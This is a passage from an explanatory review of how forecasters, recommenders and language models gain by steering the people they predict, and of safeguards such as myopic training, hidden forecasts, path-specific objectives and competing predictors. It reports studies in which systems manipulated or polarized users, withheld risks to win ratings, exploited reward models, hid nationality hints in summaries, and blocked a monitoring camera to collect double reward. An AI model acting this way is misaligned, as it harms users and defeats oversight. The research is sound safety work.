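Planning far ahead and anticipating how the decision process will react to a policy are separate abilities. In the one-state music example, the planning horizon affects neither the stable policy nor the optimal one, so comparing far-sighted and short-sighted policies would not show whether a service accounts for its influence.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses the term "train-test-deploy gap" for the difference between performance on historical data and performance after others adapt. A planner may discover this gap only after deployment, and retraining on the new rules still doesn't account for the next reaction.

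Palit and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner in a simulated loan market with 24,000 people. Approvals encouraged a group to apply again, and repaid loans made borrowers wealthier. When both learners maximized profit, the one that accounted for the response earned 7.5 million, and the ordinary reinforcement learner earned 1.1 million. The ordinary learner ended up approving almost everyone. Even a lender that ignored the response should have learned to refuse loans likely to default, so part of the difference may be due to poor training.

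The better-informed lender still left a wealth gap of 1,181 between men and women. When its objective also penalized that gap, the gap fell to 47 and the lender kept about two-thirds of its profit. Accounting for the response made the lender better at changing the population, but its objective determined whether the change reduced inequality.

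## Experiments on which training methods learn to steer

An objective can reward steering without the learner learning to steer. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, therefore distinguish incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner would learn the behavior more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

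A system that predicts which articles people will click could become more accurate by driving away readers who are harder to predict. The incentive to do this stays hidden if training never connects today's recommendations with who visits tomorrow. Even if training reveals the incentive, a small network with little data may fail to pursue it. So when a learner doesn't steer, the reason may be its training method or its limited ability. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

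### A prediction test and a game against one's past self

In the prediction test, a learner forecasts two random numbers in every round. Both have mean zero and variance σ², so the best forecasts under squared error are 0 and 0. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance in the next round. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current loss and reduces the next round's loss by σ². With a discount factor of γ, this wrong forecast lowers the total loss when γσ² exceeds 0.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes such forecasts.

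In the game, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1, so cooperating is better if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ = 0, so the agent should defect, and cooperation counts as failure. The game tests whether training keeps a learner short-sighted when its designer wants it to be. Because the agent makes no forecasts, the game can't show whether a predictor would sacrifice accuracy.

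Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. In the prediction test, gradient descent adjusts the forecasts to reduce the current round's error, which pulls them towards zero. In the game, the agent learned with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when it has brought more reward. With γ = 0, the algorithm credits each action only with its immediate reward.

### Selection over longer periods

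The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common way to tune learning algorithms. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% of the learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the learners' parameters, so this outer loop selects forecasts and strategies as well as settings.

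Learners in large populations often failed both tests. Failures were more common in larger populations because these were more likely to include an unusual learner that did well by steering. Shorter intervals also made failures more common by giving the outer loop more chances to copy such a learner.

The outer loop compared learners only on the last step of each interval, but their earlier choices affected that step. If σ² = 1 in the prediction test, an honest learner has an expected total squared error of 2 in every round, while one that keeps its forecast just above 0.5 has about 1.25. Gradient descent would correct the wrong forecast, but the outer loop copies the learner that makes it because its error is lower. The company that chose between its traffic services in two cities by their annual losses had the same problem.

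To check this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over the last T steps. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1. A powerful outer loop that optimizes reward over several steps can therefore undo the short-sightedness of the inner training, even though the designer hasn't changed the reward.

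### When the current action reveals the past one

Population-based training produced cooperation even with T = 1, when the outer loop evaluated a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the training exploited a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to be in the better state.

In their example, five agents always cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. In the next round, the new defector earns 0.5 because the agent it replaced had cooperated in that environment, while the original defector earns −0.5. The outer loop replaces the original with a copy of the new one. Both defectors then earn −0.5, less than the remaining cooperators, so the outer loop starts to replace them. Defection spreads only briefly, even though it is the better choice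 in any single round.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, can make a similar mistake without any outer loop. The agent in the game can't observe its previous choice, so with γ = 0 it averages the rewards that have followed each action. If both previous choices were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent takes the action with the higher estimate 95% of the time, so it usually repeats its previous choice. Most defections then follow defections and earn −0.5, while most cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. As a result, the estimated value of cooperating can end up about as high as that of defecting.

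In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The same failure occurred in ten of a larger set of 30 runs that included these five. The failures persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, although nobody has proved that they would last forever. The agent always learned to defect unless it started with both a first state that recorded cooperation and one artificial memory of being punished for defecting.

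Setting γ to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behavior. The Q-learning agent can learn to cooperate even though it gives no weight to later rewards. It would defect if it could estimate the value of each action separately for each previous choice. Comparing the optimal policies for long and short horizons would not reveal this failure, because cooperation is not optimal for the objective on which the agent trained.

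### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping, in which N learners rotate through N copies of the environment, changing places every round. If N is larger than the selection interval, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop next compares the learners. In the game, a cooperating agent still gives up 0.5, but the agent that takes its place receives the benefit of 1. Cooperation therefore helps a competitor, so selection no longer favors cooperation.

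Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten with T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation in every run, because an agent's current action no longer indicated what had last happened in its environment.

The method relies on the copies being similar and not affecting one another. This is easy to arrange in a small game, but readers of a news site change as they use it, and a model that suits one group may not suit another.

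### A predictor of news clicks

Krueger and colleagues also tested a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each round, the system predicts what a user will click and puts one article at the top. This raises that user type's interest in similar articles. Users of that type also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. The system can therefore make clicks easier to predict by changing users' interests or by changing which users visit.

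The recommender was a small neural network trained on clicks by gradient descent. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred rounds, a single user type usually dominated the audience.

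The simulation makes every top article affect its readers, so some change occurs even without the outer loop. Among learners with the same accuracy, the outer loop was associated with larger changes in interests and in the audience when accuracy was above about 60%, and with smaller changes when it was lower. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. But comparing learners at equal accuracy is confounded, because a narrower audience itself raises accuracy. The pattern also depended on starting with a balanced audience and having the audience change faster than people's interests.

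Context swapping failed in this experiment. It had no clear effect on the size or speed of the changes when the outer loop was running, and it hampered learning when the outer loop was off. The 20 audiences started out identical but diverged, so swapping kept moving each learner to an audience for which its predictions were wrong.

### Simulated users and a far-sighted recommender

The click predictor was scored on accuracy, whereas commercial recommenders more often maximize engagement, such as clicks or listening time. A system with that goal can still gain by changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, even though it has no forecast to distort.

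Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared recommenders with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 on simulated users. User preferences and item types are directions on a circle, and engagement is higher when the two are closer. Users' preferences start near 130°. Users choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80°, and even more consistently near 270°, so a recommender can get the most engagement by moving them to 270°.

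The far-sighted recommender concentrated users' preferences near 270°. The short-sighted one pushed them in the same direction, but much less. With random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues use to approximate natural change, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards 80°.

To measure the shift, they scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' actual preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives the totals.

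| Recommender | Engagement under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| γ = 0.99 | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| γ = 0, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| γ = 0.99, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The longer horizon raised engagement by 31%. But that figure doesn't show that users ended up choosing items they would, on average, have slightly disliked under their original preferences, and would have disliked more if their preferences had changed naturally.

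The penalty discourages such shifts by giving all three scores equal weight in the recommender's objective, so the recommender gains little from teaching people to like what they would otherwise have rejected. With γ = 0.99, the penalty lowered engagement by 30% but greatly raised the other two scores. This doesn't prove that users were better off, because the recommender had trained on those same scores. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that initial and natural preferences are imperfect standards. A system that tried to keep people's tastes fixed would also hinder changes they might welcome.

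A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on past recommendations and choices to estimate how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They trained far-sighted recommenders on users simulated by this network. For the recommender without a penalty, the network estimated a combined score of 7.17, more than twice the true value of 3.36. For the recommender with a penalty, it estimated 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The estimates ranked the two correctly but made the more manipulative one look much safer than it was. The method requires an assumption about how preferences determine choices. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that a far-sighted recommender would exploit its influence.

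### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define a related problem, user tampering, in two parts. Tampering is learnable if a recommender can affect people's hidden preferences and would increase its expected reward by doing so. A recommender exploits tampering if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. The first definition roughly describes having an incentive to tamper, and the second describes acting on it.

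Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward of 1 for each click. If a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on later left-wing articles rises, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users who see left-wing articles likewise become more likely to click on right-wing ones. Studies of polarization on social media inspired this rule, though Kasirzadeh and Evans stress that it is a great simplification.

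If a user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, showing eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses an expected 2.4 clicks. If this raises the user's click rate on left-wing articles to 55%, the recommender makes up the loss after showing 16 of them. The tactic would therefore increase total clicks over 30 recommendations. Over ten, only two recommendations would remain, and even a 75% click rate would not make up the loss.

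Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender with γ = 0.999, which gives almost full weight to all 30 articles. For partisan users, it learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user favored. In the second quarter it showed mostly articles from the opposing side, and in the second half mostly articles from the user's own side. For centrists, whose preferences it couldn't change, it recommended centrist articles. It used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training data.

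The contrast with centrists suggests that the recommender was exploiting its influence and not just exploring. However, Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train a short-sighted recommender or one whose users had fixed preferences, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the polarization came from the longer horizon. Tampering also brought little benefit. A simple rule that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck to the source with the most clicks per article earned similar rewards. Yet repeated training kept producing the polarizing policy, so a learner can fail to find a safer policy that performs almost as well.

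### Longer horizons on real platforms

Companies have tested far-sighted recommenders on real people, but their tests mostly measure engagement or sales. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes an experiment on YouTube. The existing system ranked videos by predicted immediate engagement, while the new one maximized engagement over several days. Both used the same network structure and input data, so the objective was the main difference between them. Carroll and colleagues cite this work among systems that brought significant gains in practice. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) reported that YouTube had fully launched a system that optimizes long-term rewards and accounts for the value of a user leaving a list of recommendations.

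The largest measured effect among these live tests comes from *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), which tested recommendations of shows that users had not heard before. A policy that optimized listening over 60 days raised a 60-day measure of listening by 81% compared with a short-term policy. The two policies mostly recommended different shows.

The policy could have produced that gain without changing anyone's taste. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of starting a show they would listen to for five hours, and a 5% chance of starting one they would listen to for twenty. A short-term recommender picks the first show, because the user is more likely to start it. A 60-day recommender picks the second, because it brings an expected 1 hour of listening instead of 0.5, even if the user's preferences never change. To find out whether preferences do change, the platform would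 have to measure them separately, for example by giving some users random recommendations for a while afterwards.

Other live tests leave the same question open. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a six-week experiment on a system with about two billion daily users. The far-sighted policy, which ignored rewards 15 or more steps ahead, improved the two main measures by 4–10% while showing people about the same number of recommendations. *AdaGamma* (2026) varies the discount factor with the user's state. In a four-week test on coupon recommendations by JD Logistics, it increased orders per user with almost the same total discount in both groups.

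Some objectives are designed to reward changing people's habits. Pinterest's system in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) rewards a recommendation for later engagement in the same session, giving more weight to engagement that follows sooner. It also rewards exploration, because retention depends partly on people finding new uses for the service. A user who takes up cooking after seeing recipes may be glad of it, so a change in interests is not in itself evidence of manipulation.

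Whether a longer horizon helps depends on the data. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) tested discount factors (γ) from 0.5 to 0.999, which correspond to effective horizons of 2 to 1,000 steps. The main score rose with γ, while the secondary scores peaked at 0.99. *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2023) used datasets of product and other reviews and found that rewards gradually fell as γ rose from 0 to 0.99. The paper's tentative explanation is that these datasets contain hardly any long-term effects, so planning would only add noise. A test on such data could not reveal an incentive to steer, no matter how capable the learner was.

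Offline evaluation that relies on a model of how users respond also cannot reliably detect changes in users that the model does not represent. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), supervised models were slightly better at retrieving the items that users went on to choose, but a recommender that maximized discounted rewards over a session had the highest estimated long-term value. This looks like the trade of present accuracy for later gains, but the estimate relied on such a response model.

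### Language models trained on user feedback

Developers can also train chatbots on users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had a language model talk to the users, collected the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trained the model to produce more of the highly rated replies, and repeated the process. Each conversation lasted one or two turns.

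Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In conversations about personal problems, the model learned to encourage violence or drug use when a user wanted approval for it. When only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and behaved normally with the rest. The model started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained for safety. Larger Gemma-2 models developed similar problems.

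These conversations had only one turn, so the model could not gain by changing a user's later behavior and instead exploited the user's existing wish for approval. In another experiment, which comes closer to steering, a user who was unsure about, say, trying a cigarette asked for advice, then decided what to do and rated the rest of the conversation. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience, so they gave higher ratings afterwards. The trained model left out the risks and made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, though they think a model might learn to identify the few people who would react this way.

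They also tried training over up to ten steps, expecting that a longer horizon might make manipulation worse. Manipulation did not increase significantly compared with training over one or two steps, but the ten-step training was unstable, which suggests that the method was too weak to exploit the longer horizon. An incentive to manipulate could therefore exist without the model learning to act on it, and better long-horizon training could change the result even if the users and rewards stayed the same.

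*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) also found similar behavior under short and long training. It compared training a model on single replies with training it on whole conversations with simulated users. In the longer version, the model continued from its own earlier replies and received the average score of all its replies. In both versions it learned some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once and offering users a list of options. These tricks exploit the reward model, a separate network that scores the replies, and don't require any change in the user. The comparison doesn't show that a longer horizon produced more manipulation.

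Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used "Love" reactions from people talking to Meta's chatbot to train a reward model. The model's input included up to ten turns of earlier conversation, but its horizon was a single reply, because it predicted the reaction to that reply and not to later ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, so the paper combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

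Training can account for later turns in several ways. *UserRL* (2025) compares giving every turn the same reward with giving each turn the discounted rewards that follow it. Accounting for later turns can help users if the rewards reflect what they want. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to consider how a reply would affect the rest of a conversation. The reward combined success at the user's task with a judge's rating of the interaction and a penalty for length. In simulated document writing, looking one, two or three turns ahead worked better than rewarding only the immediate reply, and looking further ahead generally improved the documents and saved effort. In one example, the trained model asked the user about the tone of the writing and suggested adding anecdotes.

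Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write documents with an AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the far-sighted model, and people spent 10.4% less time. The study compared this model with models that lacked the training, not with models trained on different horizons, so the evidence comparing horizons comes only from simulated users.

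## Ways to keep a predictor from steering

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when forecasts don't affect outcomes. Boeken and colleagues point out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. When forecasts do affect outcomes, a designer can change the objective or the training so that making the population more predictable no longer improves the predictor's score.

In the two-road traffic example, a false forecast of 45 minutes in the first week permanently moves drivers to the more predictable road. The table compares this plan with honest forecasting over 52 weeks.

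| What the service counts as its loss | Honest | False first forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All 52 weeks | 5,200 | 1,600 |
| The first week only | 100 | 325 |
| All 52 weeks, as if drivers had stayed on the first road | 5,200 | 5,425 |
| The excess over an honest rival forecasting the same trips | 0 | 225 |

Only the first objective rewards the false forecast. The other three give up different things and can fail in different ways.

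### Shortening the horizon

The simplest change is to set the discount factor γ to 0, which removes the term γV(d′) from Bellman's equation. The institution must also measure each loss before the population responds, because otherwise it can still improve its score by choosing forecasts that change the outcome. With both changes, the honest forecast is optimal. A credit bureau can score itself this way, but a newspaper that forecasts a bank run cannot, because its readers react before anyone knows the outcome.

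A horizon that is merely short gives less protection. Suppose the price-forecasting service, with κ = 0.1 and no forgetting, makes a new two-month plan every month and publishes only the plan's first forecast. It exaggerates by two percentage points at first, but the effects accumulate, and after five years the rate has risen from 70% to about 87%.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a one-step objective with a substitute for the missing foresight. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In state s, the agent picks the action a that maximizes

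r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. This estimate takes the place of the discounted value of later states. Using a causal diagram, Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

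One experiment compared different optimization horizons in a small grid world. An agent had to push a block into a hole while a camera monitored the hole and ended the task once a block went in. If the agent blocked the camera's view, it could push in two blocks and collect the reward twice. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons they still performed well without blocking the camera.

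The overseer has to predict how useful an action will be, not measure it afterwards. In another experiment, an AI system summarized loan applications and was supposed to omit the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary and based the system's approval score on the result. The system learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model acted on the hints. The one-step objective didn't prevent this because the approval score already included the later outcome. A bank would make the same mistake if it approved this year's forecasts based on how accurate next year's forecasts turned out to be.

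A designer can choose an objective between one step and the full horizon by counting only the rewards from the next M steps. Rewards after the cut-off then have no direct weight, whereas discounting only reduces their weight gradually. They can still matter indirectly, because they influence the agent's later actions, which affect the rewards before the cut-off. Farquhar and colleagues expect this objective to be less harmful than optimizing the full horizon, but consider its effects hard to predict.

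### Scoring forecasts that nobody saw

A predictor can't influence an outcome through a forecast that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, therefore propose hiding a small random share of forecasts. An automatic system scores the hidden forecasts, and the predictor gets a reward of zero for the rest. Its best forecast is then the expected outcome given that nobody sees the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) models this as two parallel worlds, one where people read the forecast and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the second, so the predictor has no incentive to influence the first.

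Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned without a public forecast, plus 60% of the forecast amount. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not. For example, if a company would earn 6 without a public forecast, the network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast makes the company earn 7.8, whereas a public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

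Whether this inaccuracy matters depends on what people want to know. A driver asking how long a trip will take wants a forecast that accounts for how everyone reacts to it. City planners trying to prevent jams want the counterfactual forecast, which shows where jams would form if the city did nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about forecasts of risks, which people would like to be self-negating.

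The method also gathers usable data slowly. If a service hides 1% of its forecasts, it must make 100,000 forecasts to get 1,000 outcomes to learn from. The hidden cases must also reveal the outcome being forecast. For example, a hidden forecast of whether a treatment will work can be checked only if doctors try the treatment without seeing the forecast.

Hiding forecasts does not remove the incentive to steer when the population has memory and the predictor plans ahead. Suppose the price service hides 1% of its forecasts, without knowing in advance which ones, and adds up its losses over two months, counting only months with hidden forecasts. The loss from a misstatement in the first month now rarely counts, but the benefit in the second month rarely counts either, and these two changes nearly cancel. If the rate starts at 70%, the best first forecast is still 72.0%. Armstrong and O'Rourke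 avoid this problem by ending the predictor's task after each answer, which amounts to setting γ = 0 between forecasts.

They also warn against asking a second predictor the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

A designer can hide forecasts in imaginary cases instead of real ones. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* removes forecasts only from the model that the system uses for planning. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues similarly suggested forecasting for a simulated world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. Users then always get an answer, but if every real forecast is public, no outcome directly tests the model's beliefs about a world without forecasts.

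### Cutting only some of the paths

Hiding forecasts blocks all their effects, including harmless ones. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) block only the effects that pass through a "delicate" part of the state, such as people's political views. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy for an agent to manipulate.

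Let z be the delicate part of the state and s the rest. The designer picks a default action and estimates how z would develop after it. The agent then evaluates each possible action as if z developed that way, regardless of the action's real effect on z. In Bellman's equation, V(s′, z̄′) replaces V(s′, z′), where z̄′ is the next value of z estimated under the default action and doesn't depend on the agent's choice. In the third row of the traffic table, z is the drivers' choice of road.

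The designer can get z̄′ by simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how z normally changes, or keeping z at its present value. None of these requires the agent to hold the real z constant, so the approach differs from penalizing changes in people's preferences. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent takes the long way and gets a reward of 1, because its objective is calculated as if the person would still be in the way. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent does use the short path.

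Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also returned to the simulated news recommender in which an outer loop copied the most successful learners. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence users' loyalty to the site, and the outer loop compared learners as if interests had followed their default course. Interests changed less than under ordinary selection, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. Interests still changed even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users grow to like whatever they see.

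Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call this condition stability and doubt that anyone can prove it in advance. Removing the incentive also requires a good causal model. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify the required effects, because they would have to show how the rest of the world responds to one action while people's preferences respond to another, which never happens. A simulator can estimate these effects, but only as reliably as it models people. The designer must also decide which influences are acceptable, which is partly an ethical choice.

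### Training without any reward for consequences

The safeguards so far change how a designer scores forecasts, but Bengio and colleagues restrict the whole training process. Their 2026 design trains a predictor on a fixed set of records to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from those records and a chosen prior. The training objective, the update rule and the choice between saved versions must not reward, penalize or rank a predictor for the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying it. The predictor may still learn to forecast these consequences, since a forecast about them can be right or wrong like any other forecast.

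They express part of this requirement as a symmetry. Let σ be a relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves every prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q answers the relabelled question. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if

J(σQ) = J(Q)

for every predictor Q and every such σ. The update rule must have the same symmetry, so that the chance of moving from σQ to σQ′ equals the chance of moving from Q to Q′.

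An invariant objective can't reward a predictor for the consequences of deploying it. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but deploying each makes a different outcome more likely, and the prior gives both outcomes the same probability. If training favours the first predictor because of its outcome, swapping the outcomes would reverse the preference. An invariant objective must give the same scores after the swap, so it can't have had that preference. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior is invariant, but they argue the point about rewards only informally and leave the exact relation between the symmetry and the broader ban to future work.

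Their example is a number z that goes up or down by one at each step. If the published probability of an upward step is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could bring z to +10 by giving upward steps a high probability when z is below 10 and a low probability when z is above it. Invariance rules this out, because any push at z must come with an equal and opposite push at −z. But the same mirror symmetry would allow a predictor to bring z to zero, or to push it away from zero on both sides, much as the price service pushes its rate away from 50%. Preventing that outward push requires other symmetries, or the broader rule that training never rewards the results of deployment.

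#### The safety bound

Training could still produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it, with a filter that withholds risky answers, would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit. They group predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that share. At every stage of training,

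probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof takes a weighted average over the bands. If at most one predictor in a million were dangerous in each band, and training multiplied that share by no more than 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

It is hard to show that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training never searches for dangerous predictors, and that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a filter for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a real network, one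 faulty feature could cause thousands of errors in the same direction. They acknowledge that researchers can't directly compute C or R, and that a search could show a low estimate of R to be wrong but couldn't prove it right.

The argument from rarity gives little protection against mild steering, because predictors that steer mildly may be common. For example, a price forecaster could make the same simple error repeatedly by exaggerating every forecast away from 50%. Training on past records is a better defence in this case because it penalizes the exaggeration and never rewards its later effects.

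#### Publishing a forecast that changes the outcome

The predictor can estimate what would happen if the system published a particular forecast q. A separate program then looks for a value that would remain correct after publication:

q = Q(y | x, publish q).

If several values qualify, the program chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. In the bank-run example, where 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true, it would publish 10%. If no value qualifies, the program picks one that leaves roughly the smallest gap between forecast and outcome. For drivers who stay away whenever the forecast is 50% or more, it would publish 50%, which leaves a gap of 50 percentage points.

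This doesn't stop forecasts from influencing people. Publishing 10% is a deliberate choice to calm depositors, but the criterion behind it is on record and someone is responsible for it. If the criterion were the lowest expected loss over future rounds, the program would steer people just as a long-horizon predictor does.

So far, the design's safety is supported only by argument, not by experiments on a working system. The 2026 paper specifies what the record-preparation step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that the AI institute Mila was building such a system.

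### Making predictors compete

Hudson removes the reward for predictability by comparing predictors with one another. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. For two predictors forecasting the same population d, the difference in expected loss is

[H(d) + D(f₁, d)] − [H(d) + D(f₂, d)] = D(f₁, d) − D(f₂, d).

The population's unpredictability H cancels when two predictors' scores are compared. Making the population more predictable helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage. Boeken and colleagues' proposal to score the error D alone has the same effect, but it requires an estimate of the true probabilities.

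Hudson considers a decision-maker who asks for a forecast for each available action and then takes one. In the earlier example, two actions have success chances of 50% and 25%, and a lone forecaster gains by giving the first action only 20%. If a rival forecaster gives it 50%, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action, the decision-maker still takes the first action. Under the Brier score, the 20% forecast then does 0.09 worse on average than the honest one. If both forecasters understated the first action's chances, either could gain by switching to the honest forecast.

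Hudson proves that, if all the predictors know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium this decision-maker takes the best action and the predictors forecast its outcome honestly. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Forecasts for actions not taken may still be somewhat inaccurate, because nobody observes their outcomes. The decision-maker can correct this by sometimes choosing at random, and can limit the random choice to actions that would be acceptable if the true probabilities were known.

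Hudson tested the method on simulated decisions with eight actions and eight outcomes. By design, the training let each model improve its score by influencing the decision. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions taken, because they pushed the decision-maker towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's benefit stopped growing. When the models competed for zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy and the benefit kept improving.

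In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training with two differing predictions from the same model removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision. The experiments used one-step decisions, without a population on which earlier forecasts have lasting effects, so they don't test long-horizon steering.

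The assumption that competitors have equal knowledge matters more over many rounds. Competition removes the reward for making a population predictable, but it can reward a predictor for making the population hard for its rivals to predict. Suppose two traffic services are equally accurate on Route A, but only one has sensors on Route B, where its rival misses the average travel time by 3 minutes. If the better-equipped service issues a false forecast that sends drivers to Route B, it falls 225 points behind, then gains 9 points a week and recovers the loss in 25 weeks.

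### Selection after deployment

A company that selects predictors by a year of deployment results brings back a year-long horizon, as the traffic services in two cities showed. The same happens without deliberate selection when customers move to the forecaster with the best record. Hudson lists such economic competition among the ways steering could arise even if nobody trains for it.

In reply, Bengio and colleagues propose choosing between versions only by their performance on the fixed records. That protects a single training run, but it prevents developers from using the most realistic evidence of a predictor's mistakes to choose a better version. Bengio and colleagues do let developers add outcomes observed after deployment to the records for a later run, where those outcomes inform the next predictor without rewarding the previous one. Developers who want to compare deployed versions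 could test them on the same cases, so that H cancels, or use a path-specific score as in the recommender experiment. Customers need not follow either solution, and they may see only each forecaster's total error on its own clients.

### Influence without intent

Adding later outcomes to the records also carries forward the effects of old forecasts. Suppose a fault makes the price service forecast five points too high every month, with κ = 0.1 and no forgetting. The rate rises by half a point a month, or six points a year. A new predictor trained on the latest data would treat the higher rate as the true one, and its forecasts would keep the rate there even if they were honest.

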